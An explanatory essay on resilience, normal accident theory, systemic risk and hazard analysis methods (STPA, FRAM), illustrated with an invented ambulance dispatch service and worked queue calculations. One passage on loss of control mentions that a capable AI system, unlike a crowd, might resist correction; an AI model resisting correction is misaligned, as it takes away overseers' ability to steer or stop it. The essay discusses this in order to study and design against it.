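# Resilience, loss of control and contingency planning in the design of socio-technical systems

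## What resilience, loss of control and contingency planning mean

Resilience is the capacity of a system to keep its essential functions going through a shock, to recover from it and to adapt afterwards. A shock is any event, from outside or inside, that pushes the system away from normal working. Loss of control is a state in which nobody responsible can steer or stop the system in time to prevent serious harm. A contingency plan is a prepared set of triggers, decisions, roles and resources for a failure that prevention did not stop. Engineers, ecologists, sociologists and physicists have worked on parts of this subject, often separately, and they sometimes use the same word for different things.

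Socio-technical systems are made up of people, organisations, rules and machines that together deliver a service, and nobody can understand them by studying the pieces separately. When someone makes an emergency call, a call-taker asks questions in a set order, software proposes an ambulance, a crew drives it through traffic, and a hospital has to have a bed free. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues, 2023) uses emergency treatment as its example of a "system of systems" because it depends on hospital management, power, roads and communications. A well-maintained ambulance is no help if the telephone exchange is down. The glossary also defines a system partly by its function. People need to know what counts as acceptable performance before they can maintain or restore it.

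### Ordinary risk and systemic risk

The usual measure of a risk is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the damage it does. Two systems can score the same on this measure even if one is much more likely to fail all at once. Suppose each of a hundred clinics has a 1 percent chance of a power cut on any given day, so that on average one clinic a day loses power. If the cuts are independent, six or more clinics lose power on the same day about once in five years. If all hundred clinics instead depend on a single cable that fails one day in a hundred, the average is still one clinic a day, but every clinic loses power at the same time three or four times a year.

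Systemic risk is the risk that connected parts fail together, or one after another, so that the whole system suffers. Helbing (2013), in *Globally networked risks and how to respond*, stresses cascades, or failures that run in sequence, in which a small local fault can in principle do unlimited damage as the number of connected parts grows. He adds that strong connections can produce event sizes that follow a power law, in which the chance of an event larger than *x* falls off as *x*^−*a*. If *a* lies between 1 and 2, the standard deviation does not exist. If *a* is below 1, the mean does not exist either, so "probability times damage" is undefined. Any real network is finite, so its true average loss is finite too, but one future event can be large enough to greatly change the average computed from past records.

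These shocks can come from outside a system or from within it. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, contrasts an earthquake, whose probability does not depend on the condition of the town it hits, with a power grid in which a few failed elements overload their neighbours. An insurer can estimate how often earthquakes above a given size occur, but a similar estimate for grid failures is little use without a model of how the parts affect one another. Mentges and colleagues make a related distinction between managing risk, which deals with specific threats that someone has foreseen, and managing resilience, which accepts that some threats will be missed, and they treat the two as complementary.

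### What resilience has meant

*The Resilience Concept* (Gößling-Reisemann, Hellige and Thier, 2018) traces the word "resilience" from a Latin verb for jumping back, through Francis Bacon's physics, to the engineer Thomas Tredgold, who in the 1820s devised a "modulus of resilience" to measure a beam's power to resist an impact. The word's present meaning in the study of systems comes mainly from the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling.

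Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguished two properties that his colleagues had treated as one. He defined stability as how quickly a system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance, and resilience as how much disturbance it can absorb and still persist with the same internal relationships. His example was a Canadian forest subject to outbreaks of the spruce budworm, an insect that kills fir trees. Between outbreaks, fir crowds out spruce and birch; during an outbreak, spruce and birch become more common. Holling described the forest as very unstable but very resilient, because the large swings in its populations preserve the mix of trees.

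Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, renamed the pair, and the newer names have stuck. Engineering resilience is resistance to disturbance and speed of return to one steady state. Ecological resilience is the size of disturbance a system can take before it flips into a different state. A ball in a valley shows the difference. Engineering resilience concerns how hard the ball is to move and how fast it rolls back; ecological resilience concerns how far someone can push it before it crosses the ridge into the next valley. The valley can also grow shallower with time, so that an ever smaller push is enough. An abrupt move to a different state that is hard to reverse is a systemic shift. (The terms are easy to mix up: Schweitzer, Andres and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling social resilience*, quote Holling's 1973 definition of stability as if it were his definition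 of resilience.)

The distinction matters to designers because improving one kind of resilience can reduce the other. Wild herds in east and south Africa grazed the grasslands in intense bursts, which protected deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses from competitors that were more productive but needed more water. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing. Output rose and became more regular, but the deep-rooted grasses declined, and a drought that the grassland would once have withstood could now turn it into scrub.

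Holling also claims that reducing variability always makes the regulated part of a system less resilient, citing physiological data. Cold-blooded land animals can survive a range of body temperatures about 40 degrees Celsius wide, compared with 30 for cold-blooded water animals and 20 for warm-blooded animals, which regulate their temperature most tightly. Yet Holling himself points out that birds and mammals flourish, although they use roughly ten times as much energy. Tight control can therefore be worthwhile despite its drawbacks. It is unclear how far this applies to a bank or a hospital. Gößling-Reisemann and colleagues warn that much of the history of resilience as a concept consists of analogies drawn too quickly from nature to society.

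More recent work divides resilience into functions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on advanced AI guided by nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, name four: resist, absorb, recover and adapt. In a cyberattack, extra login checks help an organisation resist, and cutting off infected machines while a backup runs the critical operations lets it absorb the attack. It recovers by rebuilding from offline copies and adapts by reporting the incident so that others can learn from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same list but adds "identify" at the start. "Resist" here includes measures that make a shock less likely, which many engineers would call prevention. Bengio and colleagues, whose examples come from older kinds of risk, concede that there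 is little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harms.

Schweitzer uses only two dimensions of resilience: robustness, the structural ability to withstand a shock, and adaptivity, the dynamic ability to respond and recover. The attacks of 11 September 2001 wrecked an internet exchange in Manhattan that carried 70 percent of transatlantic traffic, yet global routing was working normally again within hours. Schweitzer, Andres and colleagues attribute the recovery to adaptivity, because the hardware was badly damaged and the traffic found other routes. Some robustness was also necessary, since those routes had to exist already. Schweitzer doesn't think that more of both is always better, because managers of a highly adaptable organisation may reorganise it so often that they weaken the structure that made it robust.

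### Perrow's normal accidents

Some designs may make certain failures unavoidable, however carefully people work. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this argument, known as normal accident theory, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. It rests on two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see or understand. It is tightly coupled when there is so little slack or delay between parts that a problem spreads from one part to the next before anyone can act.

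The argument is that every part of a system can fail, including its procedures and its operators, so designers add safeguards. In a complex system, two or more small failures will occasionally combine in a way that no designer foresaw, defeating the safeguards and baffling the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the damage spreads before the operators can work out what is happening. Such an accident is "normal" in the sense that it follows from the design, even if it is very rare.

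The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* sorts systems by the two properties:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant, chemical plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line, trade school | University |

A dam can fail disastrously, but the failure is easy to understand because one component breaks and takes the others with it. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but they do little harm because someone can find a substitute teacher or reverse a bad decision. Only systems in the top right cell combine unexpected interactions with failures that spread quickly. At Three Mile Island, four things went wrong. Three had happened before, and staff could easily have handled any of the four on its own. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.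 Over half the core melted, and all of it might have if a newcomer had not arrived about two hours in and seen the problem afresh.

Perrow also saw no clear way to give such plants both the central command and the local discretion they need. Tight coupling requires central command, because there is no time to confer and only the people at the top have the whole picture. But the plants are also complex, and only the operators can make sense of unexpected interactions, so they need discretion to act.

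Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, but reject his pessimism about preventing accidents. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, though they agree that it can backfire. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also replace hazardous materials with harmless ones, simplify the system or loosen the coupling. They can also protect people in accidents whose causes they haven't predicted, as lifeboats do when a ship sinks. They say air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately divided the airspace and kept aircraft well apart.

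The two camps disagree less than they seem to. *Accidents, Normal* lists redesign for simpler interactions and looser coupling among the remedies, along with scaling back or abandoning the most dangerous systems. It also observes that almost all systems that began as both complex and tightly coupled have since moved out of that category. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether anyone will accept the lost efficiency. The theory also covers fewer accidents than its fame suggests. The entry attributes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to large, avoidable human mistakes and does not count them as system accidents. Because system accidents are rare by definition, a long record without one is only weak evidence against the theory, which makes it more useful for guiding design than for predicting accidents.

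### Two ways of losing control

The operators Perrow describes lost control because they could not understand the plant quickly enough. Helbing goes further, arguing that beyond a certain density and strength of connection, a system can become uncontrollable even when the people in charge are skilled, well informed and doing their best. His main example is the crowd disaster. As people pack together, unintended pushes pass from body to body and add up. Above a critical density, the forces vary sharply in size and direction, people stumble, others fall over them, and those who cannot get up may suffocate. This can happen without anyone panicking or behaving badly, so policing behaviour will not prevent it, and some kinds of crowd control make it worse.

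The physical evidence for this is good. *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters* reports two sudden transitions as crowding increases, from smooth flow to stop-and-go waves and then to "turbulent" motion. *Crowd turbulence* (2007) analyses video from the Jamarat Bridge near Mecca, in which people partly lose control of their own movement at seven or more per square metre. *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025) describes measurements from the San Fermín festival in Pamplona, where hundreds of people began to circle together without direction at about four per square metre. These thresholds mark different phenomena, and their values vary with the method of measurement, so stewards should not treat any of them as a safe limit.

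*Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (2012) reports that at the 2010 Love Parade in Duisburg, Germany, crowd turbulence was visible in one spot on the access ramp by about 16:34 and covered almost the ramp's full width around 16:53. The spread took about 19 minutes, which is little time for control room staff to notice a problem, agree on a response and act.

Helbing extends the argument to finance and to global networks generally, where the evidence for it is weaker. He cites the British Academy's judgment on the 2008 crisis that individual risks may rightly have looked small while "the risk to the system as a whole was vast". This fits his thesis but does not establish a critical threshold of the kind researchers have measured in crowds.

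In debates about AI, by contrast, loss of control usually means that a machine operates outside anyone's direction, with "no clear path to regaining control". That phrase comes from the *International AI Safety Report* definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). Unlike a crowd, which has no aims and does not work against the stewards, a capable AI system might resist correction. The two senses still overlap. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) ties control to setting and achieving goals. It concludes that people and groups can lose some control to AI far below superhuman ability, and that the potential for such losses has long existed.

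### Helbing's design principles

If skill and good intentions cannot guarantee control, the remedy has to lie in the design. Helbing proposes these principles:

- Run at least one backup in parallel with the main system, and build it on different principles, so that one cause cannot disable both.
- Limit the size of the system, which puts a ceiling on the possible damage.
- Isolate affected parts before the damage spreads. Where that cannot happen fast enough, build in weak points that break first and cheaply, as a fuse does in a circuit or a crush zone in a car.
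- Slow the dynamics when they threaten to outrun the operators, for instance with a transaction fee that applies only when markets drop.
- Thin out the connections, since a sparser network gives contagion fewer paths.
- Prepare contingency plans for possible cascades, and exercise them.

He supports the list with reasoning and examples but does not test it by comparing systems that follow it with systems that do not. Some items also conflict. A parallel backup adds parts and connections, which was Perrow's concern about redundancy, and a smaller or sparser system loses some of the reserves that a larger one can share.

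### The stages of one failure

Absorbing shocks, avoiding systemic shifts and planning for contingencies apply at successive stages of a single failure. In a hypothetical regional ambulance dispatch service, calls rise and the dispatch software slows during a heatwave. The service absorbs this shock by using spare call-takers and idle vehicles to handle the extra load, which on most hot days is enough to keep the public from noticing a problem.

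Suppose the heat lasts. Callers who have waited too long hang up and redial, so the queue now creates more calls. Ambulances are stuck outside full hospitals, so fewer are free, callers wait longer, and more of them redial. The service is close to a systemic shift, because the backlog can keep growing even after the heat ends. More of the same spare capacity may no longer help. The service has to break the loop, perhaps by merging repeat calls or sending patients to hospitals outside the region.

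If that fails too, dispatchers no longer know which crews are free, and the software's proposals are worthless. Under the contingency plan, a named duty manager then switches the service to a fallback mode when a preset trigger is reached. This mode delivers the essential part of the service in a simpler way, using paper cards, radio, and one area for each crew. Response is slower and cruder, but the staff regain control of the service.

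Schweitzer describes the same course in general terms, as a long period of relative stability, a fast breakdown and a slow recovery. He argues that intervention should aim to slow the breakdown. Central banks did this in 2008, when they let some smaller banks fail and gave the rest more time. In the invented dispatch service, a slower breakdown would give the duty manager more time to choose when to change over, before the queue becomes unmanageable. Staff have to print the paper cards and practise with them well before the heatwave.

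## Mapping the system and finding where control can fail

Deciding what to print on the paper cards requires knowing what the dispatch service needs to work and where its staff could lose control of it. Analysts start by mapping the system. They name the essential service, draw a boundary around the system that delivers it, list what the service depends on, and mark anything that several parts share.

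### Service, boundary and dependencies

The invented ambulance dispatch service receives 50 emergency calls an hour and can normally handle up to 60. One cloud provider hosts the software that ranks calls by urgency and assigns vehicles. If the software goes down, the paper fallback can handle 30 calls an hour.

The essential service is getting a suitable ambulance to each emergency caller in time to help. Managers who identified the software as the essential service would focus on keeping it running and might never ask how much of the work could continue without it. Without the software, the service can handle 30 of the 50 calls it receives each hour, which leaves 20 an hour waiting.

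The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) advises drawing the system boundary to include the parts over which the designers have some control. The engineers of a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not the wind or the position of the nearest city. In the invented service, the provider's data centre lies outside the boundary, while the contract with the provider, the alarm that signals an outage and the paper cards lie inside it.

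The list of dependencies has to include those outside the system boundary, and it is easy to leave some off. One useful rule comes from FRAM, a method for modelling how people actually do their work. In *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hollnagel (2018) requires anything a function needs to appear in the model as the output of another function. If assigning a vehicle takes a list of free crews, another function has to produce that list, and that function in turn needs a data network. To keep the chain from going on forever, Hollnagel lets the analyst stop at anything that will stay constant throughout the activity, such as staff competence. A map meant for emergencies needs a stricter stopping rule. Mains power is constant on an ordinary night but may not be in a storm, so the analyst should stop only at things that would stay constant through the shocks in question.

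A list for the invented service might look like this:

| Dependency | Supplier | Normal dispatch needs it | Paper fallback needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking and assignment software | Cloud provider | Yes | No |
| Vehicle positions | Mobile network | Yes | No |
| Incoming telephone lines | Telephone company | Yes | Yes |
| Power in the control room | Grid, then a generator | Yes | Yes |
| Call-takers and dispatchers | The service itself | Yes | Yes |
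| Phone numbers of off-duty staff | Cloud provider | No | Yes |

The last row is the sort of thing that people discover only by making the list. Paper dispatch takes more hands, and the numbers for calling those people in are on the servers that have just gone down. One outage would therefore remove the software and weaken the backup for it, which makes this a common-cause failure, the failure of several supposedly separate parts for one shared reason. (Suppliers that look independent can also share something further back, such as a rented AI model.)

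Aircraft designers have missed a shared dependency of this kind. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner battery that one manufacturer expected to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had fans and valves for clearing smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them, so they could not properly direct smoke out of the cabin.

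### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A dependency map shows what can go missing, but it helps less with accidents in which every part is present and works as designed. The Mars Polar Lander's software was supposed to cut the descent engines when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. Engineers expected the sensors to give false signals as the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. When the false signals came, the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. In Washington state, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled cars being carried on ferries, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

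Nancy Leveson, one of the engineers who disputed Perrow's pessimism, developed an accident model to cover such cases. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, issues commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller also needs a working picture of the process, called a process model, to choose the next command. Accidents happen when control fails to keep the system within safe limits, whether because a part broke or because parts that had not failed interacted badly.

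Leveson and Thomas give an example from a flight simulator at the University of Graz, where pilots kept breaking the pedals. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software did not reproduce this dip. Without that feedback, the pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. The best solution was to change the software rather than strengthen the pedals or train the pilots better.

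### STPA, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems in advance. It starts with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable. Two losses are enough for the invented dispatch service: a patient dies or suffers lasting harm that a timely ambulance would have prevented, or a crash injures a crew member or another road user.

Next come the hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside are bad enough. The invented service has at least three:

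- An emergency call waits longer than its urgency allows.
- A crew is driving to a call that it cannot reach or treat.
- Part of the region has no ambulance within reach.

"The cloud provider goes down" is one cause of the first hazard, so it does not belong on this list. An analyst who lists it at this stage may overlook the other causes. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe" in describing them, because the point is to spell out what unsafe means. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, such as "no emergency call may wait longer than its urgency allows". A further constraint is that if a call does wait too long, someone must notice and act on it. Neither constraint prescribes a piece of equipment, so the designers are free to look for the best solution.

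The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who can command whom, with commands running down and feedback running up. In the invented service, the duty manager is at the top and can order the switch to paper. The dispatchers are next and can overrule the software below them. The software sends assignments to screens in the vehicles, and the crews, at the bottom, send back their positions and status. A downward arrow means only that one level can give another a command. Crews may not receive the command, or may have a good reason to disobey it.

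Sometimes drawing the system is enough to expose a fault. Here, dispatchers on the radio and the software on the screen can send the same crew to two different places, and no rule determines which instruction takes priority. The duty manager decides when to abandon the software but has no display showing how old its vehicle positions are. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) describes a similar exercise on software outages, in which workshop participants read a primer for Google's on-call engineers and identified the controller, the controlled process, the control actions and the feedback. A dispatch service could start from its own manual in the same way, but would need to check the result with the people on shift.

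With the structure in place, the analyst goes through each command and asks when it could create a hazard. There are four ways. The controller fails to give the command; gives it when it is dangerous; gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or, for a command that lasts, stops it too soon or keeps it up too long. Each unsafe control action, turned round, yields a constraint on the design:

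| Kind | Unsafe control action in the invented service | Design constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software assigns no vehicle to a life-threatening call while a suitable one is free. | The software must assign a vehicle within a set time or alert a dispatcher. |
| Given when dangerous | The software assigns a vehicle that already has a patient on board. | The software must not assign an occupied vehicle. |
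| Too late | The duty manager orders the switch to paper after dispatchers have lost track of the crews. | The duty manager must order the switch while dispatchers still have a list of crews recent enough to copy. |
| Too early | Dispatchers go back to the software before staff have entered the calls taken on paper. | The software must not resume assigning vehicles until every open paper call is in it. |
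| Kept up too long | The duty manager keeps the paper system running after the software is fit for use. | The duty manager must end the fallback once the software passes a check and holds all open calls. |

Each entry has to include the circumstances, because assigning a vehicle is dangerous only in some of them. The entry must describe the actual circumstances, so "the software assigns a vehicle that its records wrongly show as free" would be a poor entry because it mixes the unsafe action with one of its causes. In the last entry, each unnecessary hour on paper adds 20 calls to the queue, since 50 calls arrive an hour and 30 are handled. This danger is easy to underrate because paper seems like the cautious choice.

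An entry should be included even if an existing safeguard might prevent the harm. In the first entry, a dispatcher might notice the problem, but Leveson and Thomas point out that STPA is a worst-case method, and the dispatcher may be busy. Engineers would also want the software to assign the vehicle whether or not a dispatcher would notice.

The last step is to work out what could cause each unsafe action. Suppose the software assigns an occupied vehicle. The server may have malfunctioned, or the program may follow a bad rule, such as counting every vehicle near a hospital as free. A dispatcher may have entered the wrong instruction. Or the software's record of the vehicle may be wrong, perhaps because the crew had no signal to send their last message and the program defaults to "available" when a status is missing. These causes need different remedies. The last one needs a small design change,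 so that the software defaults to "unknown" instead. To cover security, the analyst also asks how an attacker could forge or block the crew's message.

Harm can also occur when a correct command doesn't reach the people who must act on it. The software may pick the right vehicle and send the assignment, but the screen in the cab stays blank. Designers therefore need to have the crew confirm the assignment, with an alert if no confirmation arrives.

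### STPA against older methods

Long before STPA, engineers looked for hazards using fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In fault tree analysis, they start with one unwanted event, such as "no vehicle assigned", and work down through AND and OR branches to the smallest combinations of failures that would cause it. In FMEA, they list how each component could fail and trace the effects upwards.

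Leveson and Thomas state that in all of the many evaluations so far, STPA found everything the older methods did and much more, at much lower cost. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) says STPA is often considered to cover all the causes that the older techniques cover, and more. Two independent comparisons are less favorable to STPA.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The task was to derive safety requirements for the software, and the averages were as follows:

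| | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements found | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Share of requirement types covered | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The groups using STPA identified the most requirements, by a statistically significant margin. They were also the slowest, which contradicts the claim that STPA takes less effort, at least for beginners. Sessions were limited to two hours, so these groups may have run out of time.

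The first row deserves some caution because each average rests on only three group reports. The total included only what the groups themselves listed, and there was no independent list to check it against. The three shares also add up to 1, which would happen if no two methods ever produced the same requirement, which seems unlikely, or if the researchers counted duplicates separately. If they counted duplicates separately, the score mostly reflects the length of each list. The coverage of different types is probably a better guide, and STPA's lead over FMEA on that measure is small.

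Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a collision and then brakes. FMEA identified 21 hazards and STPA 22. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched eleven of the STPA hazards, because two STPA entries each covered two FMEA entries. FMEA alone found eight hazards, and STPA alone found eleven. (The paper's diagram shows nine for STPA, but its detailed list supports eleven.) The researchers called the results similar overall, although STPA gave a fuller account of causes, especially communication failures. The eight hazards that only FMEA found are evidence against the idea that STPA finds everything the older methods find.

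Google's evidence is more encouraging but less controlled. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports a pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects in a Google service. The company judged that finding them at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Nobody tried another method on the same service, so the pilot shows that STPA can produce useful results quickly, but not that it was the best choice. Google evidently thought it was, and its reliability engineers went on to adopt STAMP, as Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) describe in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*.

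An organisation that already uses FMEA has good reason to keep it and to add STPA where software and people share control. FMEA ranks problems by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. STPA has no equivalent step, although analysts can rank its results by the losses they lead to.

### FRAM and everyday variation

Sulaman and colleagues found no human-error hazards with either method, and suggest this is because the braking system involves so little human input. A dispatch room involves a great deal of human input, most of which is neither an error nor described in the manual. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from this ordinary work.

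Hollnagel assumes that things go right and go wrong in much the same way. Procedures never cover every situation, and time and information are short, so people constantly adjust what they do. These adjustments are approximate but nearly always good enough. Occasionally several coincide and reinforce one another, and the outcome is far larger than anyone would expect from any one of them. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, by analogy with small pushes that set a structure swinging.

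The analyst first describes each function by up to six aspects. For "to assign a vehicle" in the invented service, these could be:

- Input, which starts the function: a ranked call
- Output: an assignment
- Precondition: crews have logged on
- Resource: free vehicles
- Control: the dispatch rules
- Time: the deadline set by the call's urgency

Two functions are potentially coupled when the output of one is an aspect of the other. The analyst then describes how each function varies in practice, follows the couplings to see where variations could combine, and recommends which variations to dampen and which to encourage.

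On a busy night in the invented service, call-takers might shorten their questions to keep the queue down. They then know less about each patient, so they mark more calls as urgent to be safe. Crews, tired from a run of urgent calls, wait a few minutes before reporting that they are free. Dispatchers see fewer available vehicles and borrow from the next district, which leaves that district uncovered. Each action is sensible on its own, but an STPA table built from the official procedures could easily miss their combined effect.

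Researchers disagree somewhat about how different FRAM and STAMP are. Baxter (2011), in *Resilience Engineering*, puts them in the same family because both replace chains of cause and effect with a view of the whole system. Hollnagel groups STAMP with accident methods, which concentrate on why something went wrong. That description fits CAST, the STAMP-based method for investigating accidents, better than it fits STPA, which engineers can begin before the system exists. FRAM is also not limited to work that goes well. ICAO (2024), the UN's aviation agency, notes in its guidance that FRAM began as a tool for accident investigation and can be used to study past events or possible future ones.

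The choice between STPA and FRAM depends on what the organisation needs to know. STPA suits a design that is still open to change, or any decision where a missing or mistimed command could do harm, because it produces requirements that someone can build and test. FRAM suits a service that already runs and relies on its staff's judgement, particularly if managers suspect that practice has moved away from the manual. FRAM takes more interpretation, and Hollnagel warns readers not to treat his guide as a cookbook. The invented service would benefit from using STPA on the software and the switch to paper, then using FRAM on a busy night shift and adding its findings to the STPA control structure.

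### Revising the map

Even a careful analysis describes the system only as people understood it at the time. *STPD* (Harel, 2026) argues that this is a basic limitation of STPA, which assumes that designers can identify most dangerous situations in advance. According to the paper, that assumption no longer holds for systems whose surroundings keep changing, whose AI components change their behaviour, and whose operators may each understand the situation differently. The number of possible states also makes dangerous situations hard to identify in advance, since a system with only 30 on/off conditions has more than a billion states.

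Harel's example of mismatched understanding is a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar in 2001. A GPS unit held the coordinates of a Taliban target, but when someone replaced its battery, it restarted in navigation mode with its own position in place of the target's. Nothing had broken, but the unit's state no longer fitted the mission. The case shows how much harm such a mismatch can do. It is weaker evidence that design-time analysis is hopeless, because an analyst who asked when sending coordinates would be dangerous could have thought of a restart.

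Analysts using STPA partly deal with the large number of states by starting from a few hazards and looking for circumstances in which a command would lead to one, rather than checking every state. This keeps the work manageable, but they find only the circumstances they think of. Leveson and Thomas describe their four kinds of unsafe control action as provably complete, though that guarantee does not cover the specific actions analysts list under each kind.

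Harel proposes that designers define a limited set of operating scenarios and have the system check continuously that all its parts are following the same one. If they are not, the system switches to a restricted safe mode. He acknowledges that the checking adds delay and complexity, and that the theory still needs to be formalised and validated empirically.

A service can act on the objection without adopting his whole scheme. Leveson and Thomas already treat STPA as iterative, and their causes of unsafe control include rules that become inadequate as conditions change. An organisation has to add triggers for reopening the analysis, such as a new supplier, a software update or a near miss. Google, for instance, uses STPA to anticipate problems and CAST to examine incidents afterwards, and the CAST findings can correct the STPA analysis.

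It also helps to write down the assumption behind each constraint and how to tell when it stops being true. In the invented service, the rule against assigning occupied vehicles works only if crews report their status promptly. Managers can compare the times of those reports with hospital arrival times every month. If the gap is growing, they should redo that part of the analysis before the software sends an occupied ambulance to a cardiac arrest.

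## Setting the tolerable loss and dividing effort between prevention and recovery

The map of the invented dispatch service shows that a cloud outage would cut its capacity from 60 calls an hour to 30. The harm depends on how long the outage lasts and how long callers can wait. Managers need a measure of the loss and a limit on it before they can choose between paying for fewer outages and paying for faster recovery.

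### The performance curve

The usual measure starts with a graph of how well a service is working, as a percentage of its normal level, against time. After a shock the line drops, may stay low for a while, and climbs back as people make repairs. Bruneau and colleagues used this curve in 2003 to describe how communities fare in earthquakes. They measured the loss as the area between the curve and the 100 percent line:

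Loss = ∫ (100 − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*, from the shock to full recovery

Here *Q*(*t*) is performance at time *t*. A service that runs at 60 percent for five hours loses 40 × 5 = 200 percent-hours. A shallower drop or a quicker repair reduces this loss, so the measure reflects both robustness and recovery.

A single area doesn't show the shape of the curve, though. A hospital with no power for one hour and a hospital with 90 percent of its power for ten hours both lose 100 percent-hours, but only the first has to run every ventilator on batteries.

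The choice of *Q* matters just as much. Suppose the invented dispatch service defines it as calls handled divided by calls received. During an outage, staff handle 30 of every 50 calls, so the curve sits at 60 percent, then returns to 100 percent as soon as the software is restored. It doesn't show the long queue that has built up by then. A graph of the number of people waiting is more useful, because the area under it is the total time they spend waiting. Electricity researchers use the same identity. In *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, Ahmad and Dobson (2026) point out that the area under a curve of customers without power equals the total customer minutes lost.

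### A four-hour outage

During an outage, the queue in the invented service grows by 20 calls an hour, so after four hours 80 calls are waiting. When the software returns, capacity goes back to 60 calls an hour, but 50 new calls still arrive every hour. That leaves capacity for 10 waiting calls an hour, so clearing the backlog takes eight hours.

Plotted against time, the queue forms a triangle 12 hours wide and 80 calls high, so the total waiting time is ½ × 12 × 80 = 480 call-hours. Of these, 160 build up during the outage and 320, or two thirds, after the software is back. Callers would face delays for 12 hours, although the cloud provider would record a four-hour incident. The average delay across the 600 calls that arrive in those 12 hours is 48 minutes. If dispatchers took calls strictly in order, the longest wait would be 96 minutes, for a caller who rang 2 hours and 24 minutes into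 the outage.

Managers could improve on this in several ways:

| Change to the invented service | Calls waiting when software returns | Hours to clear them | Total delay in call-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 8 | 480 |
| Outage lasts 2 hours | 40 | 4 | 120 |
| Paper fallback handles 40 calls an hour | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| Staff handle 70 calls an hour after the outage | 80 | 4 | 320 |

All four rows come from one formula. If *a* is the number of calls arriving per hour, *f* the fallback capacity, *r* the capacity after the outage and *T* the length of the outage, then

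Total delay = ½ (*a* − *f*) *T*² × [1 + (*a* − *f*) / (*r* − *a*)]

In this formula, delay grows with the square of the outage's length, so halving the outage cuts the delay by three quarters. Delay also rises sharply when a service runs close to its limit. If normal capacity were 52 calls an hour instead of 60, the backlog from the same four-hour outage would take 40 hours to clear, and the total delay would be 1,760 call-hours.

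The table also allows a rough comparison with prevention. Preventing half of all four-hour outages would save an average of 240 call-hours for each outage that would otherwise have happened. Raising the paper fallback from 30 to 40 calls an hour would save 320. The example has no prices, so it doesn't settle which to buy, but it shows that a modest improvement to the fallback can save more call-hours than a large improvement in reliability.

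The example assumes that calls arrive at a steady rate, nobody hangs up and redials, staff switch to paper instantly, and full capacity returns as soon as the software does. In practice, staff would be tired after an outage and would still have 120 calls on paper cards to account for. These simplifications all make the figure of 480 too low. The calculation also counts every hour of waiting equally. Dispatchers would respond to cardiac arrests first, so most of the delay might fall on people with minor injuries such as sprained ankles, unless sorting calls on paper works badly. The figures are therefore useful for comparing options but not for estimating deaths or injuries.

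### Impact tolerance and recovery objectives

An impact tolerance is the greatest disruption to a service that its operator or regulator will accept, stated in advance. *Operational resilience* (2022), the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's guidance for the banks and insurers that must set such tolerances, describes one way to find it. Managers imagine that the service has stopped for some period and judge the consequences. If the firm and the financial system could withstand the stoppage, the managers imagine a longer one. If they conclude that five days would threaten financial stability, the tolerance must be shorter than five days.

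Managers are supposed to ignore the cause and probability of a disruption when they set the tolerable loss, even though their field usually multiplies probability by damage. The authority assumes that disruptions will happen. Ignoring cause and probability also makes practical sense, because a caller with chest pain can wait only so long, whatever has gone wrong at the data centre, and a manager who believes an outage is very unlikely can talk himself into accepting one of any length. Probability becomes relevant later, when managers decide how much to spend on staying within the tolerance.

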